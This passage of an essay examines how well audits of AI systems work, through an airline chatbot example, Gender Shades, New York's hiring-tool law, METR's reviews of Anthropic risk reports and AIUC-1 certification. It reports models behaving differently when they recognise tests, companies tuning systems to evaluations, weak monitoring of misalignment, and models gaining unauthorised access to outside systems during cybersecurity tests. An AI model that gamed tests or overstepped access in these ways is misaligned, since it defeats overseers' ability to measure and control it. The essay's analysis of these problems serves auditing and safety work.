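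These results matter less for the airline than for auditors of AI developers, because the researchers did not test customer service or measure whether factual answers were correct. An auditor can also avoid the most obvious mistake by using the kinds of names and accounts that customers have, rather than an address at a well-known AI lab. Red-teamers need to take particular care, because a model that treats them with less suspicion than it would a stranger will seem easier to exploit than it is, and one that treats them with more will seem safer. However, Zhong and colleagues point out that tests using invented people and companies can miss behaviour that only real ones trigger.

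Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful for detecting the effect. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning records, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although many of these models still gave different answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

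Zhong and colleagues also counted how often the reasoning mentioned that the model might be in a test. The figures were 31% for GLM-4.6, 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and again below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. The newer models may recognise tests less often, or they may recognise them without writing it down. The figures can't show which, so if the reasoning doesn't mention a test, an auditor shouldn't treat that as evidence that the model didn't notice it.

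When a model's reasoning mentions a test, the kind of test it describes matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a set of safety test prompts. The reasoning sometimes described a prompt as a test of the model's ability to follow instructions, and sometimes as a test of its limits. Compliance rates were 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it described an ability test. This is a correlation, and some prompts may simply look more like ability tests and also be easier to comply with. But it suggests that recognising a test can make a model look either more or less safe than it is, so an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that every result is too favourable.

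Anthropic similarly warns on its alignment research blog that, before drawing conclusions from a failure found in an audit, researchers should ask whether the same situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there.

The airline's auditor could at least check whether the tests are easy to recognise by mixing 100 test conversations with 100 real ones, removing the labels and asking both people and a language model to sort them. If they pick out the tests most of the time, the auditor should make the tests more realistic, for example by adding typing errors or using booking references that look genuine. If they do no better than chance, the chatbot is less likely to be responding to signs of a test, though a different model might still notice signs they missed.

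A company can also tune its system to the tests. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test questions without permission. Auditors can also hide distinctive pieces of text among the questions to check later whether a model has trained on them. Neither measure stops a company from giving the auditor a specially prepared version of its system.

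### Sampling real use

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who criticised the plan for embedded evaluators, told Krywko that nobody should rely on test environments alone. He said auditors should also "find a way to sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". At the airline, auditors could do this by drawing a random sample of finished conversations from the logs. These conversations involve real customers and the configuration in use, and the chatbot receives no sign that a reviewer will later read them.

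The auditor has to choose the sample, and the log has to be complete. If the airline deleted its worst conversations before the sample was drawn, even a random sample of the rest would be misleading. To check for missing conversations, the auditor could compare the number in the log with the number of requests on the model supplier's bill, and the refunds in the log with those in the airline's accounts.

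In a Utah pilot, human review of an AI system becomes lighter as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, the state allowed Nolla Health to begin a one-year pilot in which the system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health. The system can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and it passes other cases to clinicians. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, review decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. But KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the middle stage as covering about the next 500 patients.

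During the first 100 cases, physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. If they approved all 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of prescriptions they would reject would be about 3%. This figure measures physicians' agreement with the system, and a busy physician who sees its recommendation first may agree too readily. The evidence would be stronger if some physicians wrote their own prescription before seeing the system's.

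From the 101st patient to the 500th, the state learns how the system performs when nobody checks its decisions in advance. Some patients may receive the wrong treatment before a physician notices. If reviewers found nothing wrong in those 400 cases, the upper bound on the error rate for this stage would be about 0.7%. Physicians reviewing the records could judge whether a prescription was reasonable given the photographs, but they would need the patients' weekly check-ins to know whether it worked.

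The weekly sample is mainly useful for noticing when the system gets worse, and its value depends on its size. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week. If a software update caused errors in 5% of prescriptions, they would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. If it caused errors in 1%, the chance would be only 18% in the first week and 87% after ten weeks. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably never appear in the sample.

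Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. That is far more than the 500 in the first two stages, but these are the company's own tests, and they can't show how well the system handles the photographs that Utah patients take. The company also sends the state monthly reports that include patient numbers and observed outcomes. The state could learn more by having someone outside the company choose the weekly sample and by publishing the results.

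An earlier Utah pilot shows that staged review doesn't settle every disagreement. Since January 2026, Doctronic's system has renewed existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot in April. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement for such a pilot is "a controlled test". According to Hooper Lundy, comparisons with clinicians' decisions had identified incidents rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The board and the department could accept those ratings and still disagree about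 whether patients should bear the risk while the state gathers evidence.

Steinhardt has a different objection to sampling, which he told Krywko "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". A sample from a quiet month will contain hardly any conversations about a strike. If the airline gives its chatbot a new refund tool, reviewers can't read conversations that involve the tool until customers have used it, and by then some may have lost money.

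Steinhardt is right about this, but that is a reason to test before launch in addition to sampling. Red-teamers can test how the system handles a strike or a new kind of fraud before one happens. Sampling can then show how often customers run into the problems the testers found, and reveal ordinary problems the testers missed. The airline can also give a new version copies of customers' opening messages and grade its replies without sending them. This tests the new version on real requests without risk to customers, but it works only for opening messages.

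### What would settle the point

We lack a comparison between what auditors conclude about a range of systems and how those systems then perform. A study could make this comparison with 100 companies that are each about to launch a customer-facing chatbot. Before launch, an auditor would test each chatbot and state a 95% upper bound on its serious failure rate over the next three months. Half the companies would choose their auditor, and half would get one by lottery. Within each half, some auditors would test a copy of the chatbot, while the others would have access to the live system and a record of every change. A separate team, unaware of the auditors' conclusions, would then grade 10,000 randomly chosen live conversations from each chatbot.

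If the audits are sound, the live failure rate should exceed the auditor's bound in at most about one case in each group of 25. If it exceeds the bound much more often among auditors who had only a copy of the system, better access will close much of the gap, as those who expect auditing to mature believe. If the worst results come from auditors the companies chose, that will be strong evidence for the critics' view that independence matters more. If the bounds fail too often even for independent auditors with full access, the tests themselves are a poor guide to real use.

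Such a study would be expensive. People would need about 83,000 hours to grade the million live conversations at five minutes each, so the researchers would have to use language models for most of the grading and measure the models' errors. A smaller version could begin in the sandbox that followed Singapore's pilot. The organisers would need to collect the test results this time and ask the companies for a random sample of live conversations a few months later.

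## Whether audits find faults and change what companies do

An audit of the right system at the right time helps customers only if the auditor finds important faults and the company fixes them. When this doesn't happen, the cause may be inexperience, pressure from the company or the limits of measurement, depending on which of the three views is right.

Three well-documented cases, none involving a support chatbot, help separate these explanations. They are an uninvited audit of face analysis software, a city law that requires audits of hiring tools, and outside experts' reviews of an AI developer's risk reports.

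### Face analysis companies, named in public

Joy Buolamwini began studying face analysis as a researcher at MIT. Buolamwini (2019) told a US House committee that such software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In 2017 she and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They published this audit, Gender Shades, in February 2018.

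Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access, so they put much of their work into the test set. Existing sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so a product could score well on them while misclassifying many darker-skinned people. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

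The researchers sent the companies the results before publication, then named the companies publicly. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
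| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the audit had released new versions within seven months of it. The improvement was too large to be due to chance, since even IBM, which improved least, went from about 94 errors to 46 on the 271 darker-skinned women in the set.

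It is harder to say how much of the improvement the audit caused. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't compare their progress with that of the named companies. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose their three companies at random, and some of them may already have been working on better versions. But the named companies improved most on the group the audit had singled out. Amazon and Kairos could read the same published findings, and months later they were still making errors about as often as the named companies had in 2017. The most likely explanation is that being named made companies act sooner than they otherwise would have.

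The companies also knew what the test looked like, so some of their gains may apply only to clear portraits like those of the politicians. A retest with the same photographs can't rule this out. Microsoft's 1.5% error rate represents about four errors in a small sample, so its true rate on such portraits could still have been above 3%.

Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) treats the two as separate kinds of face processing, and police use the second to look for suspects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches, as of March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although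 surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A perfect score on the Gender Shades test of gender classification would not have prevented this arrest. Better matching software would have solved only part of the problem, because people had failed to check the match against the footage.

A consumer magazine could put similar pressure on airlines by asking each airline's chatbot the same 300 refund questions and publishing a ranking. The lowest-ranked airlines would probably correct their refund answers before the next issue, but they might not fix wrong answers about visas.

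### New York's audits of hiring tools

Gender Shades happened because two researchers chose to do it, but New York City has made audits compulsory for one kind of product. Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tools are in use. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

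The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool puts forward 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American employers often use the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8, such as this one, as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

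The ratio is also easy to misread. If only 100 men and 100 women applied, a tool that treated them identically would still produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in seven. With 1,000 of each, such a gap would almost never appear. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.0 but would be useless for finding good staff.

Researchers who looked for the audits found few. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick et al. (2025) gathered 44 reports covering 116 audits, which were all they could find up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

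These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, which roughly means being the main factor in the decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool meets that test. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have one that it considers exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which of these is true.

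The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers can also see their results before deciding whether the law applies to them. In an invented example, 100 employers have their tools audited, and 40 of the tools score below 0.8. If 15 of the 60 employers with good results publish them and only one of the other 40 does, the public sees 16 audits, 15 of them favourable. The public record would then be misleading even if every auditor had done honest work.

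*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. It based this on interviews with auditors and other experts and on the small number of published audits, which came from about 20 employers in the whole city. The study had no hiring data from before and after the law, so it can't show whether particular tools became more or less fair.

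The interviews are more useful for explaining what went wrong. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed and had no clear standards for their role. An interviewee who helped companies prepare for audits said that lobbying by large employment companies had narrowed the law's scope. The drafters had also moved the duty to commission an audit from the companies that make the tools to the employers that use them.

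Groves also found that the law had some benefits. It gave auditors a standardised test, and auditors said it had led some companies to adopt wider checks on their AI. The interviewee who blamed the lobbying still thought the law, though flawed, was worth having as a first attempt.

Weak enforcement made it easier to ignore the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one problem among 32 companies,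 while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. These may not all be violations, because the Comptroller's staff were also unsure which tools the law covers. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

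Most of these faults are in the law. Without needing better auditors, lawmakers could define more clearly which tools it covers, require employers to send every result to the city, and make employers correct or withdraw a tool that does badly.

Other problems would remain under a better law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let an audit leave out some periods of past hiring if it discloses this. Two auditors could therefore use the same formula on the same tool and publish different ratios. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list unreliable data and incomplete coverage of demographic groups among the problems they met while building software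 for these audits. Their company sells audits, so they had practical experience of the work but also a financial interest in increasing demand for it.

New York's experience suggests that a lack of standards is not the main problem with AI auditing. The city gave auditors a common test, but most job applicants there still had no audit to read. In the airline's case, a law requiring every chatbot operator to publish a failure rate would achieve little if each airline could exempt itself by deciding that its chatbot was only a search tool.

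### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The auditors in New York needed little more than selection rates. An AI developer's claim that its models won't cause a catastrophe is much harder to check, and outsiders need the company's help to do it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) covers the risks from the company's models in 186 pages. It rates the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the previous rating.

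Three staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined this rating in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

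Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

An auditor can accept a conclusion and reject the evidence for it when the conclusion has more than one support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be very capable of covert action, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. In simplified form, a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and its probability is

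*P*(misaligned) × *P*(capable, if misaligned) × *P*(safeguards fail, if both).

In an invented example, a company puts these three probabilities at 1%, 0.1% and 10%, which multiply to a risk of one in a million. A reviewer accepts the 0.1% figure for capability but finds the evidence for the other two unconvincing. Even if the reviewer sets both of those to 100%, the risk is at most one in 1,000. The company and the reviewer might both call the risk low, although their figures differ by a factor of 1,000.

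If the next model is far more capable and the middle figure rises to 20%, the company's reasoning puts the risk at one in 5,000, but the reviewer can no longer rule out a risk as high as one in five. So an endorsement that depends on a model's limited capabilities has to lapse when a more capable model arrives, even if the company's safeguards don't change.

Similarly, an auditor might agree that fraud through the airline's chatbot can't cost much. If the only reason is the refund tool's $100 limit, the auditor has no evidence that the chatbot resists fraud.

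The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the METR reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and gave them less reason to expect that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model in time. They did not overturn the reviewers' best guess about the overall risk, which depended mostly on what the models could do.

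In an earlier review, of a February 2026 report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field.

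These reviews have led to some corrections. Anthropic and METR both revised their documents after METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR expected Anthropic to update the February report as well. Correcting a miscounted answer takes minutes, but building tests that would reliably reveal a misaligned model is a research problem. METR (2026) raised this problem in the spring in its review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, where it disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. The October reviewers had much the same doubt seven months later.

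Preparing for outside scrutiny can also reveal faults before the review begins. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 records of such tests but missed some. It noticed the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among the missed records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The company links the discovery of the gap to its work with METR, though it might eventually have found it anyway.

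Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Such ties could make METR reluctant to criticise Anthropic. The published reviews are some evidence against this, because evaluators who wanted only to please Anthropic would hardly have called its report "far from adequate". But the reviews don't show that METR has power Anthropic couldn't take away, since Anthropic could have vetoed the October review and no rule obliged it to act on the findings.

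METR later got much more access, for a study of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

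Readers can check less of this work than METR's staff could. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers at least know where they are relying on its word.

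### Access, independence and pressure to act

| | Gender Shades | Local Law 144 | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Black-box, with the auditors' own photographs | Hiring data, often hard to obtain | The internal version of the company's report |
| Independence | Uninvited researchers | Independent auditors whom employers commission | Outside experts who needed the company's cooperation |
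| Publicity | Results published with the companies' names | Publication required, but employers largely decide whether the law applies | Published in full, though the company had a veto |
| Consequences | Embarrassment, then new versions within seven months | No duty to fix a biased tool; weak enforcement | No duty to act |

The auditors with the least access have the clearest record of getting companies to change. Gender Shades had two advantages that many audits lack. The researchers knew the right answer for every photograph, and the fault was so common that a few hundred faces were enough to expose it. With a similarly small test, an outsider could show that a chatbot gets one refund question in five wrong, but finding a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would take far more questions. Black-box tests alone would be weak evidence about a model that might misbehave only when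 it is not being observed, and METR's reviewers needed the withheld examples to see that the monitoring had weaknesses.

None of the three could force a company to fix anything. The face analysis companies had customers who might leave and rivals with better results in the same table, and they could improve their products by retraining them. A New York employer with a poor impact ratio could take the easier option of publishing nothing.

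No single explanation fits all three cases. New York's employers had too much control over what the public saw, which supports the critics, although they exercised it more by deciding whether to publish than by pressuring auditors. METR's reviewers were experienced and willing to criticise, but still doubted that the available methods would detect a higher risk. This suggests a measurement problem, which better research may partly solve, as people who expect auditing to mature would predict. So far, though, the doubt has remained through several rounds of review.

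These cases may also be unusual, because researchers have studied them closely and the auditors published their findings. Most auditors in the 2022 survey had seen a company fail to make recommended changes, so successes like Gender Shades are probably less common than their fame suggests.

### Planting faults and randomising publicity

Researchers could test audits by planting faults. They could recruit 126 companies with support chatbots and add five known faults to a test copy of each chatbot, such as an outdated refund policy or a leak of customers' addresses. Auditors would examine the copies without knowing what the researchers had planted. Half would have black-box access, and half would also see logs and documents. Every auditor would give the researchers their working notes before writing a report for the company.

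If auditors with more access or experience found many more of the planted faults, that would support the view that the field needs to mature. Faults recorded in the auditors' notes but left out of their reports would be evidence of pressure from the companies. If even experienced auditors with full access missed most of the faults, better methods would matter more than experience or access.

To learn whether audits change what companies do, the researchers would use the real faults that auditors found in the chatbots. They would randomly divide the companies into three groups of 42. They would send companies in the first group their reports privately, publish the second group's results with the companies' names, and withhold the third group's reports for six months, except for any fault dangerous enough to need fixing at once. A separate team would then retest every chatbot with new questions.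 If 30% of companies in one group fixed their main fault and 60% did in another, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The retest should also cover a subject the auditors did not examine. If answers about refunds, which were audited, improved but answers about visas, which were not, stayed as bad as before, companies would be fixing little beyond what auditors measure. Companies that volunteered for such a study might be unusually willing to fix their faults, so a regulator with the power to choose the participants would get a more reliable answer.

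## What an audited company can truthfully tell its customers

The three views of auditing differ on what an airline may tell its customers about an audit it has paid for. People who expect auditing to mature want the airline to publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Critics of audits that companies pay for expect marketing departments to turn even a narrow report into a general endorsement. On the statistical view, a claim about reliability must include a failure rate, an upper bound and the test conditions. Tribunals and regulators have also ruled on what companies and their chatbots tell people.

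### Air Canada's bereavement fares

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario. The site's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

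Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website more trustworthy than another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

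Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Reasonable care does not require perfection, so an audit might help a company defend itself. Dated test results, and records of who removed old fare rules and when, are evidence of care. Air Canada offered little such evidence. It told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot and relied on contract terms without producing them. The decision therefore leaves open whether a better-prepared airline could have won. Business Law Today also points out that it is not a court decision.

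An audit report can also be used against a company. If an auditor had warned the airline about an outdated refund policy and the airline had left it in place, a misled customer could use the report to prove that the airline was careless. An airline whose chatbot misleads only 1 customer in 10,000 can report that rate, but it can't tell the misled customer that it isn't responsible for what the chatbot said.

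### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. In 2023 the company announced that the software had written a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The company also promoted a "hallucination guarantee", and its chief executive said it was on track for less than one severe error in a million summaries.

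Pieces Technologies later advertised a critical hallucination rate below 0.001% and a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four large Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. They settled in September 2024 without establishing the true rate.

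National Law Review notes that the agreement imposed no civil penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The agreement restricts Pieces' advertising for five years. According to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, Pieces can support a figure it advertises either by disclosing what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or by hiring an independent auditor to substantiate it. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and risks, as The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* explains.

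Hospitals learn more from the first option, because their own statisticians can use the definition and the method to judge whether the figure is plausible. Under the second, the hospitals have to trust an auditor whom the company chose and paid. A stricter agreement would have required both options.

By the zero-failure formula used earlier, the company would need about 300,000 graded summaries with no severe hallucinations to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. At five minutes each, grading them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. If the graders found one severe hallucination, they would need about 474,000 summaries in total. Supporting the 2023 claim of less than 0.1% took only about 3,000 summaries. Supporting the hoped-for rate of one in a million would have taken about three million, three times as many as the software had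 written by then.

By September 2024 the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so there were enough to grade. The company could also have relied on doctors to report errors, which is much cheaper, but doctors won't notice or report every error. Suppose they had reported ten severe errors in 5.4 million summaries. The apparent rate would be 1 in 540,000. But if they had reported only a tenth of the severe errors, the true rate would be 1 in 54,000, nearly twice the advertised maximum.

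Stanford (2026) reports on a more recent pilot of a similar tool, which drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. Physicians rated 88 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm, 21 as having mild potential and one as likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers later decided that this last summary posed no risk. Nobody reported severe harm. With no severe harm in 110 summaries, the upper bound on the share that physicians would rate as severely harmful is about 2.7%. The pilot is useful evidence that severely harmful summaries are not common, but a company could not use it to support a claim about a rate of 1 in 100,000.

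The same pilot shows how much a reported failure rate depends on the definition of failure. Feedback on 100 summaries found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. A company would have some basis for describing such a tool either as wrong a quarter of the time or as free of severe errors. Pieces had used its own severity categories and complained, fairly, that the industry had no common ones for hospital summaries. Without common categories, a company has good reason to publish its definition of failure beside the number.

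### Accuracy for the wrong users

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also pursued accuracy claims. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss, and that Workado had trained it to classify only academic writing. Even if the 98% figure held for student essays, it could mislead customers who wanted to check blog posts. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

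The FTC also finalised an order in February 2025 against DoNotPay, which had marketed a chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on how much testing is enough. The cases do show that a company needs evidence that matches its claim before it starts advertising.

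### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

Most companies would find a certificate easier to advertise than a failure rate. A certificate for AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, is closer to what the airline's customers need than one for ISO/IEC 42001, because it applies to an identified system and involves testing how that system behaves. The standard's developer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is in the insurance business. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements and discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance.

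An outside auditor accredited by AIUC examines the company's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, explains that a certificate covers a specific product and is valid for 12 months.

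Several of the requirements would matter to the airline:

- D001 calls for safeguards against hallucinated answers, such as citing a source for factual claims.
- D002 calls for expert third parties to test for hallucinations at least every three months.
- D003 restricts what the agent can do with its tools, for example by capping transactions and logging every use.
- D004 calls for third-party tests of those restrictions, also at least every three months.
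- E003 calls for a plan for hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums.
- E004 makes the company decide which changes need formal approval and who gives it.

AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The auditor would look at the refund tool's settings, payment limits and records, and testers would try to make the agent exceed its authority. These checks are good evidence about whether a fraudster can easily get money out of the chatbot.

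The audit is much weaker evidence about how often the chatbot misinforms honest customers. D002 asks for qualified testers, regular tests and a record of the results and repairs, but it sets no maximum rate of false answers, and the published requirements don't specify how many test conversations to run. Even if each quarterly test included 1,000 representative conversations and found no serious failures, the upper bound on the serious failure rate after one test would be 0.3%, or 3,000 of the airline's 1 million conversations a month. Four clean tests would lower the bound to about 0.075%, but only if nothing important about the chatbot or its customers had changed during the year.

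The standard's approach to changes also works better for common failures than for rare ones. Besides naming changes such as a new model or a material change to the instructions, E004 suggests requiring approval for other changes that shift performance on evaluations by 10%. Suppose an update lowers the chatbot's share of correct conversations from 99.9% to 99%. The score falls by less than one percentage point, but the number of wrong conversations rises from 1,000 to 10,000 a month. The airline could set a tighter limit, and would need one to catch a drop this small.

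Companies don't have to adopt every requirement. According to AIUC's submission, the optional ones include continuing monitoring of outputs across risk categories, human review of high-risk outputs, and ways for users to intervene. A certified airline would keep logs, but a customer can't assume from the certificate that anyone regularly grades a random sample of them.

There is also a problem with calling the certification independent, as BSI and Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, both do. The auditors are separate from AIUC and, according to its submission, assess the controls. But Schellman, one of those auditors, says AIUC's staff first help the client fix gaps in its policies and technology, and AIUC then runs the tests. So the same company writes the standard, helps clients meet it, tests their agents and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, which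 governs a different kind of certificate, bars certifiers from advising their own clients in this way.

An insurer has a reason to test honestly, because it loses money if an agent it insures turns out to be dangerous. That reason applies only where AIUC has a financial stake in the agent's losses, and a company can value the certificate as a sales tool without buying insurance.

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering the certification together with a SOC 2 examination. In that examination, an independent accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically several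 months. According to Bramwell, the partners call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

For the airline, the combination could establish that only authorised staff changed the chatbot's instructions between January and June, and that testers failed to make it leak passengers' details. Those are useful findings, and accountants have long experience with the first kind. But the airline can't calculate a failure rate from them, because the chatbot can give a wrong refund answer even when its access controls work perfectly.

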